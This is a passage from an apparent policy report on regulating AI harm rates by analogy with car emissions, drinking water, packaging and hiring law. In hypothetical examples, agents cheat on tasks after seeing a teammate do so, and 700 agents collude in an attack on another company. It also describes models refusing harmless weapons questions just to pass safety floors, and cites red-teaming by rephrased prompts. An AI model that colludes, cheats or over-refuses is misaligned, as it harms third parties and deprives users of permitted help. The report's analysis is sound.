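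The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force repetition and needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. Angell and colleagues also had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19%.

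The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often don't have, and it relies on an AI judge to recognize the harmful answers. The experiments covered single questions to small models that don't reason before they answer, not agents working for hours. To turn the probabilities for individual requests into an incident rate, a regulator would also have to weight each one by how often people make that request, as in the formula at the start of this section.

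Angell and colleagues also tried to predict a model's worst result on unseen questions. They used 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst result on the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rephrasings at random, so almost every question in the 70% had another version in the 30%, whereas real users will ask about things that no evaluator thought of.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a bad request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but 10 billion real ones would contain about 100. They also used toxic prompts from real users to test an existing forecasting method, which extends a line through the riskiest scores in an evaluation. For all 11 models, the method underestimated the highest chance that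 a response would begin with an offensive word.

Their solution is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the line. In two experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. One experiment was a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, and the other was a simple grid of squares with rare traps, so it's unclear how well the approach would work for a frontier model's most serious failures.

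### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The 3/n rule assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. AI agents that can communicate may break that assumption. Suppose a developer runs 1,200 agents that are meant to work separately, but they find a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them join an attack on another company's computers.

The attack that 700 agents joined could count as one incident or 700. The other company suffered one attack, but someone who wants to know how likely an agent is to join in would count 700 out of 1,200. If the developer had run a million agent sessions that month, the rate would be 1 per million by the first count and 700 per million by the second. Both counts are defensible, so anyone writing a rule that limits the rate has to specify which one to use. Otherwise, companies will choose the lower one.

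Bad behavior could also spread by example. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of tasks when it works alone, but on half of them after seeing a teammate get away with it. If a team of 100 agents does one task each, the chance that at least one cheats unprompted is about 63%, and many of the others could then follow. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would measure 1% and could badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

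Connected failures also weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a company has run a million agent sessions without an incident. If the sessions were independent, the failure rate would be below about 3 per million. But if the agents worked in teams of 100 that either all fail or all behave, the company has observed only 10,000 independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 300 per million. Even agents that never communicate may share a weakness, because they are copies of the same model. The same is true of cars that run the same software.

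### When finding problems makes a company look worse

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose two companies' products are used equally often. The first has 100 incidents and detects 90, while the second has 200 and detects 60. The second company's reported rate is a third lower, even though its product causes twice as many incidents. If it improved its monitoring and detected 120 of the 200, its reported rate would double.

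Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers must also account for unreported human crashes. Robotaxis carry sensors that record even slight contact, while NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to correct for this. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 73% below it instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit every city.

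Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers depend on. Jang used an AI model to judge from these descriptions whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. Of the 512 crashes where the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model labeled 46% as not reportable when the description never mentioned the police.

Most operators don't publish their mileage, and no federal rule requires them to. To calculate crashes per million miles for 2025, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate Waymo's mileage by drawing a straight line between two milestones the company had announced, 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026.

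Even so, outsiders can check a crash record, because police write reports, insurers pay claims, and people notice when an airbag goes off. Jang cites research based on insurance claims that also found large reductions for Waymo. A chatbot's record is harder to check. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness, and the company usually holds the only complete record of the conversation.

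A binding ceiling on the incident rate would therefore discourage a company from looking. In the fleet example, each gram above the limit had a shadow price, $\lambda$. An incident that a company records has one too, and the company also pays for the monitoring that found it. If it hides the incident, it saves $\lambda$ but risks a fine of $F$ with probability $d$, the chance that someone else finds out. Reporting pays only if

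$$d \times F > \lambda$$

If outsiders would discover one in 20 hidden incidents, the fine has to be more than 20 times what the company saves by leaving an incident out to deter hiding. The fine only deters a company from hiding incidents it knows about. A company that never monitors its system knows of no incidents, so its official rate is zero.

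## When is an average good enough, and what can be added when it is not?

Suppose one car starts to emit a gram less per kilometer and another a gram more, so the fleet's average stays the same. If the gas is carbon dioxide, the effect on the climate also stays the same. But nitrogen oxides damage people's lungs, so it matters where the two cars drive, because an extra gram outside a school does more harm than a gram less on an empty highway prevents.

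This swap is a quick way to check whether an average suits a harm. The general version writes total harm as

$$H = \sum_i c_i\, g(e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the amount that unit $i$ emits, $g$ converts an amount into harm, and $c_i$ is larger where more people are exposed. If $c_i$ is the same for every unit and harm is proportional to the amount, the formula reduces to a constant times the number of units times their average. Otherwise, the average doesn't settle the total harm, as with the toxic gas in the earlier example.

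### Conditions for using an average

An average is good enough only if each measured unit does the same harm. American drinking-water rules limit the combined amount of four trihalomethanes, chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water. The ones that contain bromine are generally riskier, so a utility can meet the limit without noticing that the mixture has become more dangerous. *Temporal and Spatial Changes in Bromine Incorporation into Drinking Water–Disinfection By-Products* raises this problem about Pennsylvania.

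An average is also good enough only if harm grows in proportion to the amount. In the Federal Register's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006), EPA concluded that chloroform, one of the four, probably causes cancer only at high exposures. If so, a town where half the homes get a high dose and half get almost none is worse off than a town where everyone gets a moderate dose.

The harm also shouldn't fall mostly on the same people. A hundred customers who each lose $1 to billing errors lose as much in total as one customer who loses $100, but many people would consider the $100 error worse. That is a judgment about fairness, which no formula can settle.

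Even when an average suits the harm, the regulator needs to know how much each kind of unit contributes and to have a test that predicts real use. Carbon dioxide is close to ideal for averaging, but the official tests have not predicted real use well, which is why the fuel meters in new European cars are so useful.

### Which AI harms suit an average

The table applies these conditions to two kinds of car pollution and four AI harms. Several of the entries are judgments that a regulator could dispute:

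| Harm | Same harm per unit | Proportional | Spread across people | Mix known | Test predicts real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from cars | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nitrogen oxides from cars | No | Not always | No | Sales, but not location | Partly |
| Errors in meeting transcripts | Roughly | Roughly | Depends on accent | By the company | Fairly well |
| Wrong advice about medication | No | No | Often not | By the company | Unclear |
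| Unfair rejections by hiring software | Roughly | Roughly | No | If audited | Fairly well |
| Help with building a weapon | No | No | No | By the company | Poorly |

Among AI harms, transcription errors are the best suited to an average. Most waste only a few seconds, so a system that gets 2% of words wrong is about twice as good as one that gets 4% wrong. But if a system gets 2% wrong for nine-tenths of its users and 20% wrong for the rest, who have a different accent, the average is only 3.8% even though the product is useless to a tenth of its users. An average for each group would fix this.

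Advice about medication is harder to judge by an average, because some mistakes only send a patient back to the pharmacist while others kill. A regulator could weight each answer by the harm it does, which would in principle meet the first condition. The expected harm is then the same whether one answer in 10,000 leads to a death or one in 10 million leads to a thousand deaths.

The weighted average is the right quantity for comparing the two risks, but nobody can estimate it for catastrophes by counting failures. A test of 100,000 questions would reveal the more common failure about ten times, but would have only a 1% chance of revealing the rarer one. The regulator needs other evidence, such as whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all and how well its safeguards resist attack.

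Some proposals would average or trade something other than harm. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests capping the computing power that developers use for high-stakes training and issuing tradable permits for it. Computing power is easy to meter, but Christoph cautions that "compute is not harm." The proposal therefore adds a risk multiplier, which requires a developer with weak safeguards to hold more permits for the same amount of computing. Each permit would then represent more nearly the same amount of harm, but only if independent evaluators can measure risk well enough to set the multiplier.

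### A worst permitted car

Nitrogen oxides and certain organic gases react in sunlight to form smog, which spreads over a whole region, so the region's total emissions matter as well as the amount on each street. America's "Tier 3" rules for new vehicles address both by combining an average with a limit on the dirtiest cars.

A manufacturer certifies each vehicle to one of several emission levels, called bins, then calculates its fleet average by weighting each bin by sales, as ICCT's *Tier 3 Motor Vehicle Emission and Fuel Standards (Final Rule)* (2014) explains. The bins are 0, 20, 30, 50, 70, 125 and 160 milligrams per mile, according to *Exhaust emission standards for light-duty vehicles* in the eCFR, an online version of the federal regulations. For most cars, the required fleet average fell from 86 milligrams per mile in model year 2017 to 30 in 2025.

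A Bin 160 vehicle emits 130 milligrams more than that average, so a company needs 13 Bin 20 cars or four to five electric cars to offset it. Without a top bin, the company could sell a car that emits 600 milligrams and offset it with 19 electric cars. The fleet would pass, but people who live near the dirtier car would still breathe its exhaust.

The 160-milligram limit still allows companies to offset dirtier vehicles below it with cleaner ones. In 2024 EPA finalized stricter "Tier 4" rules, which lower the average to 15 milligrams by 2032. They also eliminate the highest bins to ban the dirtiest vehicles and set a separate soot limit that every vehicle must meet, according to DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes Multi-Pollutant Emissions Standards for MY 2027 light-duty vehicles*. For ordinary cars, the top bin is now 70. But if a company's gasoline cars average 30 milligrams and half its sales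 are electric, its fleet averages 15 without any improvement to the gasoline cars.

EPA's *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026) explains that because electric cars count as zero, manufacturers did not plan to reduce other vehicles' emissions much in model years 2027 and 2028. When the outlook for electric car sales worsened, those plans no longer worked, and in May 2026 EPA proposed to delay Tier 4 until 2029. According to DieselNet, California kept the average at 30 milligrams but limited how far electric cars can count toward it, which puts more pressure on carmakers to reduce emissions from gasoline cars.

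The effect of the top bin is hard to separate from that of the falling average, because both apply to the same cars. But the top bin does rule out the 600-milligram car, which the average alone would allow.

### A bag that should weigh 500 grams

No machine fills every bag of flour with exactly 500 grams. If the law required at least 500 grams in each bag, a company whose machine has a standard deviation of 5 grams would have to aim for about 515, and about one bag in 700 would still be too light. The average bag would hold about 15 grams extra, which customers would probably pay for.

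Since 1976, European Union law has offered an alternative that combines three rules. The bags in a batch must contain at least 500 grams on average. No more than about 2.5% of the bags may fall short by more than a set tolerance, which is 15 grams for a bag of this size. No bag may fall short by more than twice the tolerance, or 30 grams. American rules also combine an average with a limit on the shortage in individual packages.

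The company with the accurate machine can now aim for 500 grams, because only about one bag in 700 will weigh less than 485. A company whose machine has a standard deviation of 10 grams can't, because almost 7% of its bags would weigh less than 485. It has to aim for about 504.6 grams to bring that share down to 2.5%, and remove the rare bag under 470. The extra 4.6 grams per bag adds up to 4.6 metric tons of flour over a million bags, so the company has a good reason to buy a more accurate machine.

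The average protects someone who buys flour every week, but a one-time buyer relies on the two limits. These rules have lasted a long time, which suggests they are practical to enforce but doesn't show how much underfilling they have prevented.

### A limit in every neighborhood

American water utilities once had to keep trihalomethanes, a group of chlorination byproducts, to an average of no more than 80 micrograms per liter across their whole system. A system whose four neighborhoods had yearly averages of 50, 60, 70 and 100 would average 70 and pass, even though people in the last neighborhood drank water that averaged 20 micrograms per liter over the limit.

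In the Federal Register, EPA reports that 5% of systems that met the old limits had at least one location with a yearly average above 80 for trihalomethanes, and 3% had one above 60 for haloacetic acids. Some of these averages were as much as 25% above those levels. A utility with two treatment plants could also use good water from one to offset poor water from the other, even though the plants served different people.

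The 2006 rule kept the same limits but applied them to the yearly average at each monitoring location. EPA and its advisers had considered the stricter options of halving the limits everywhere or requiring every sample to pass. They preferred the average at each location because only the systems with the biggest problems would have to change their treatment.

A utility can still choose convenient places to measure, so EPA first required most systems to find their worst locations. Engineers expected these to be where water had been in the pipes the longest, but in more than half of the samples in an earlier survey, the highest readings came from somewhere else.

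Averaging over the year still hides peaks. A location with quarterly readings of 45, 60, 140 and 55 averages 75 and passes. EPA therefore added warning levels that require a utility to look for the cause of high readings before it breaks the limit. *Spatial and seasonal variation in disinfection byproducts concentrations*, a study of a rural system in Kentucky, reports a mean of 65 micrograms for trihalomethanes, but 28 individual samples were above 80. The researchers took most of their samples in summer and fall, so the true yearly mean may differ.

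The rule exposed problems. According to EPA, community water systems had more health-based violations of this rule in 2017 than of any other drinking-water rule. More than half of the systems in violation got water from another utility, so they had limited control over the water they received.

The health benefit is less certain. EPA acknowledged in 2006 that the evidence showed only that these byproducts might cause cancer or harm pregnancies. *Analysis of Cumulative Cancer Risk Associated with Disinfection Byproducts* reports a more recent population-weighted average of 26 micrograms of trihalomethanes per liter, about a third of the limit. But a national average can't show what happened in the worst neighborhoods, which were the reason for the change.

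### A minimum under a moving target

When Congress told NHTSA in 2007 to base fuel economy targets on a feature such as size, it also set a minimum for each company's American-made cars. They must average at least 27.5 mpg or 92% of the average that NHTSA projects for all new cars, whichever is higher. NHTSA sets this minimum in advance, so it stays the same if buyers switch to bigger cars than expected.

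If the projected average is 40 mpg, the minimum is 36.8. A company that makes only large cars might have a size-based target of 35 mpg, but its American-made cars would still have to reach 36.8. It can't meet the minimum by buying credits from a rival or transferring them from its trucks.

The existing minimum is narrow because it excludes imported cars and, more importantly, light trucks, which make up most new vehicles. *Biden Needs to Set Strong Clean Car Standards* (2021), from the energy-efficiency group ACEEE, reports that new vehicles had improved by only 1.4% a year since 2012, partly because targets loosened as buyers moved to SUVs. ACEEE called for a minimum for all new vehicles, regardless of the size mix. The existing minimum has also lost its force since Congress repealed the fines.

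### A fair total and an unfair test

Hiring law offers a different reason to look beyond the overall result. In the 1970s, a Connecticut state agency used a written test as the first step in choosing supervisors. Candidates who failed couldn't continue. Black candidates passed much less often than white ones, but the agency later promoted a larger share of the black candidates:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
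|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Some of the black candidates who failed the test sued. The agency argued that it had not discriminated, because its final result favored black candidates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected this defense five to four. The majority reasoned that the law protects individuals, and that someone eliminated by an unfair test gains nothing when the employer promotes another person of the same race. The agency could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

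The dissenting judges raised the serious objection that it seemed inconsistent to let the candidates use group statistics to show that the test was unfair, but stop the employer from answering with group statistics of its own. They also worried that employers would drop tests altogether or turn to quotas.

The ruling applies naturally to hiring software, which often does the first screening. If the software rejects too many qualified women and a recruiter compensates by favoring women at the interview stage, the women the software rejected still don't get an interview.

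The same reasoning doesn't apply to every AI system with several steps. When a separate filter blocks a chatbot's dangerous answer, the user never sees it, so the final output is usually the right thing to measure. Testing the model without its filter makes sense if someone could remove the filter, as users can with a model they download.

### Adding a category floor to an AI test

The model in the ten-category example averaged 90% even though it scored only 9% on weapons. A category floor, a minimum score in each category, would stop it. This table uses a floor of 80%, together with the original requirement of 90% on average:

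| Change to the test | Average | Weapons score | Average alone | Average and floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 9% | Pass | Fail |
| Count weapons half as much | 94.3% | 9% | Pass | Fail |
| Add 100 easy weapons questions | 94.6% | 54.5% | Pass | Fail |
| Add 400 easy weapons questions | 97.3% | 81.8% | Pass | Pass |
| Drop weapons | 99.0% | None | Pass | Pass |

The floor makes the weights irrelevant to this model, but a company that controls the questions can still dilute the category or remove it, so the regulator has to fix the list of categories and the mix of questions in each. The water rule required similar work, because a limit at every location is of little use if the utility picks the locations.

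An 80% floor also allows 20 unsafe answers out of 100, which may be acceptable for rude jokes but not for weapons. A regulator could set higher floors for worse hazards.

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) makes an untested proposal to apply the idea to permission to use an AI system. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and how easily others can audit it. In high-risk settings, the system would have to reach the minimum on each of the five, so excellent records couldn't make up for a shutdown switch that doesn't work. Saparning would allow a weighted average for low-risk office uses, which fits the conditions above.

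### Limits on the worst answers

The packaging rules could become a limit on severity. Take the three models from the earlier example, which all had a mean harm rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a regulator requires a mean of at most 2, no more than 2.5% of answers rated above 20, and none rated above 60:

| Model | Harm ratings of 100 answers | Mean | Above 20 | Above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
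| A | All at 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 95 at 0, five at 40 | 2 | 5% | 0 |
| C | 95 at 0, the others at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 | 2 | 3% | 1 |

Only model A passes. Models B and C break the second rule, and C also breaks the third. The absolute limit separates B from C, which the average of the worst 5% could not do.

A chatbot's rare failures are harder to detect than an underweight bag of flour, which an inspector can simply weigh. A model that gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 tries has about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 questions without giving one. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of safety. But even one catastrophic answer is strong evidence of a problem and should at least lead to an investigation, however good the average is.

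### Fixing the mix and publishing the count

In the earlier example, a company reduced its incident rate from 10 per million sessions to 1 by adding a harmless spelling tool. A regulator can prevent this by choosing fixed weights $w_i^*$ and calculating

$$\text{standardized rate} = \sum_i w_i^* r_i$$

If the regulator gives risky sessions and spelling sessions half the weight each, the standardized rate stays at 5 per million when the company expands the spelling tool. It falls only when one kind of session becomes safer. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers use the same idea by matching the areas where its cars drive.

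A fixed mix goes out of date as people find new uses for AI. It also gives a company no credit for moving customers from a risky product to a safer one, which is sometimes the best thing the company can do. Publishing the actual rate alongside the standardized one would show both effects.

Either way, outsiders need to know what the company counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives an example from a related problem, measuring the cost of building a model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but this excluded the cost of R1, the more powerful model that V3 had learned from. Casper and colleagues recommend itemized reports that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.

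For incident rates, an itemized report would list the number of sessions of each type, the number of incidents of each severity, and how the company looked for incidents. It would also specify whether an attack by 700 agents counts as one incident or 700. A reader could then calculate the rate however they liked.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and computing power, because a developer who faces only one can avoid it by shifting to the other. Kaplan's idea of tracking both pretraining loss and the finished model's abilities would also make this kind of shifting harder.

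### Fresh questions and outside samples

A test works better if the developer hasn't seen it and can't choose which attempts count. An outside evaluator could keep the questions secret, replace them regularly and publish every result, as Singh and colleagues asked Arena to do with private scores. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a model could pass in July and fail in January without changing. The evaluator can correct for this by including some of the same secret questions in both versions.

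Evaluators could also sample real conversations themselves, as an inspector takes bags from a warehouse instead of accepting the ones the packer offers. If one conversation in 10,000 contains serious harm, they would need a random sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. If nearly all the harm occurs in the 1% of conversations about medication, they could sample only those and would need about 300 for the same chance. To estimate the overall rate of harm, they would multiply the rate in that sample by 1%, the share of conversations that are about medication.

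Conversations contain private information, so someone would have to remove names and other identifying details before an outsider read them. That's difficult when a person has described an unusual illness or a family dispute. And as with detected incidents, a reader may not be able to tell whether the user was harmed.

The evidence for these additions varies a lot:

| Addition | Best evidence so far | Main uncertainty for AI |
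|---|---|---|
| A floor for each category | Water systems passed on average while some locations were over the limit | Whether models become safer or just refuse more |
| A limit on severity | Long use in car and packaging rules | Whether tests can find the severe cases |
| A fixed mix | Adjusting for road type cut Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10% | Who chooses the mix, and how often it changes |
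| Fresh, secret questions | Training on Arena data doubled a model's ArenaHard result but barely helped elsewhere | Whether evaluators can keep enough questions secret |
| Outside samples of real use | Drivers' fuel records revealed a large gap in Europe's car tests | Privacy, and how to recognize harm |
| Measuring throughout the period | US banks that reported daily averages didn't seem to shrink at quarter-end | What to do when a company changes its model midway |

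Secret questions have the most direct support, because the evidence for them comes from AI models. Adjusting for the mix has worked as a way of measuring cars, but not yet as a legal limit. The arguments for category floors and severity limits in AI are mostly by analogy. The analogies are good because the arithmetic is the same, but nobody has shown that a law of this kind makes chatbots safer.

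### How often a good model would fail by chance

Every additional floor gives a good model another opportunity to fail by bad luck. Imagine a model that answers safely 95% of the time in every category, and a floor of 90%. If $f$ is its chance of falling below the floor in one category, and the results are independent, its chance of failing at least one of $k$ categories is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With 20 questions in a category, the model falls below the floor when it gives three or more unsafe answers, which happens 7.5% of the time. The table shows what follows for ten categories and for 31, the number of risks in China's standard:

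| Questions per category | Fails one given category | Fails at least one of 10 | Fails at least one of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5% | 54% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 11% | 30% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

So a regulator that set a floor for each of China's 31 risks but tested each with only 20 questions would fail this model nine times out of ten. Bad models are also more likely to pass when samples are small. A model that answers safely only 85% of the time in a category has a 40% chance of scoring at least 90% on 20 questions, but a 10% chance on 100.

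For dangerous uses, Saparning would also require the lower end of the margin of error to be above the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, where many people think it belongs. With a one-sided 95% margin and 100 questions per category, a model would need at least 96 safe answers to show that its true rate is above 90%. A model that answers safely 95% of the time would reach 96 in a single category 44% of the time, but in all ten categories only about once in 4,000 attempts. With 1,000 questions per category, it would almost always pass, so a rule this strict needs a much bigger test.

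An option that takes less testing is to retest any category the model fails, using new questions. With 100 questions per category, this reduces the 95% model's chance of failing at least one of ten categories from 11% to about 0.1%. But it also gives a model that is safe only 85% of the time in one category a second chance to pass there, which raises its chance of passing that category from 10% to 19%. The regulator has to decide whether wrongly failing a model is worse than wrongly passing one, and the answer should be different for weapons than for rude jokes.

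### Other costs

The easiest way to pass a floor on weapons is to refuse every question that mentions them, including harmless ones, such as a question about a cannon in a museum. China's standard addresses this by also limiting refusals of ordinary questions. To catch excessive caution in each of the 31 categories, a regulator would need 31 more tests, for a total of 62. With 100 questions per test, the 95% model would fail at least one test about half the time.

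Large tests cost money, though perhaps less than companies would claim. A test with 300 questions in each of 31 categories has 9,300 questions. If each answer costs $2 to grade, grading the whole test costs $18,600, which is trivial for a company that builds frontier models. If each question is instead a task that takes an AI agent hours and costs $50 to run and grade, the bill is $465,000, and the evaluator has to pay it again after each major update.

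New floors also create new targets. Under Tier 3, a car that emits 52 milligrams counts as 70 in the fleet average, while one that emits 50 counts as 50. Cutting 2 milligrams therefore lowers the counted figure by 20, but a further cut from 50 to 31 doesn't change it. An AI developer who has to reach 80% in each category would work on the category at 78% and ignore the one at 82%, just as Chicago's schools seem to have focused on students near the pass mark. Keeping the average as well as the floors helps, because every additional safe answer still counts toward the average.

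A company may also fail because of something it can't fix. Many small companies build products on models they rent from a larger developer, much as small water systems buy water from a bigger utility. Some commenters on the water rule objected that it would hold these systems responsible for water they didn't control, and that small ones could hardly afford to sue a supplier. EPA answered that a contract with the supplier could specify the water's quality. A start-up with a medical chatbot would have the same problem if a new version of the underlying model pushed the chatbot below a floor. A regulator could avoid this by testing the larger developer's model too.
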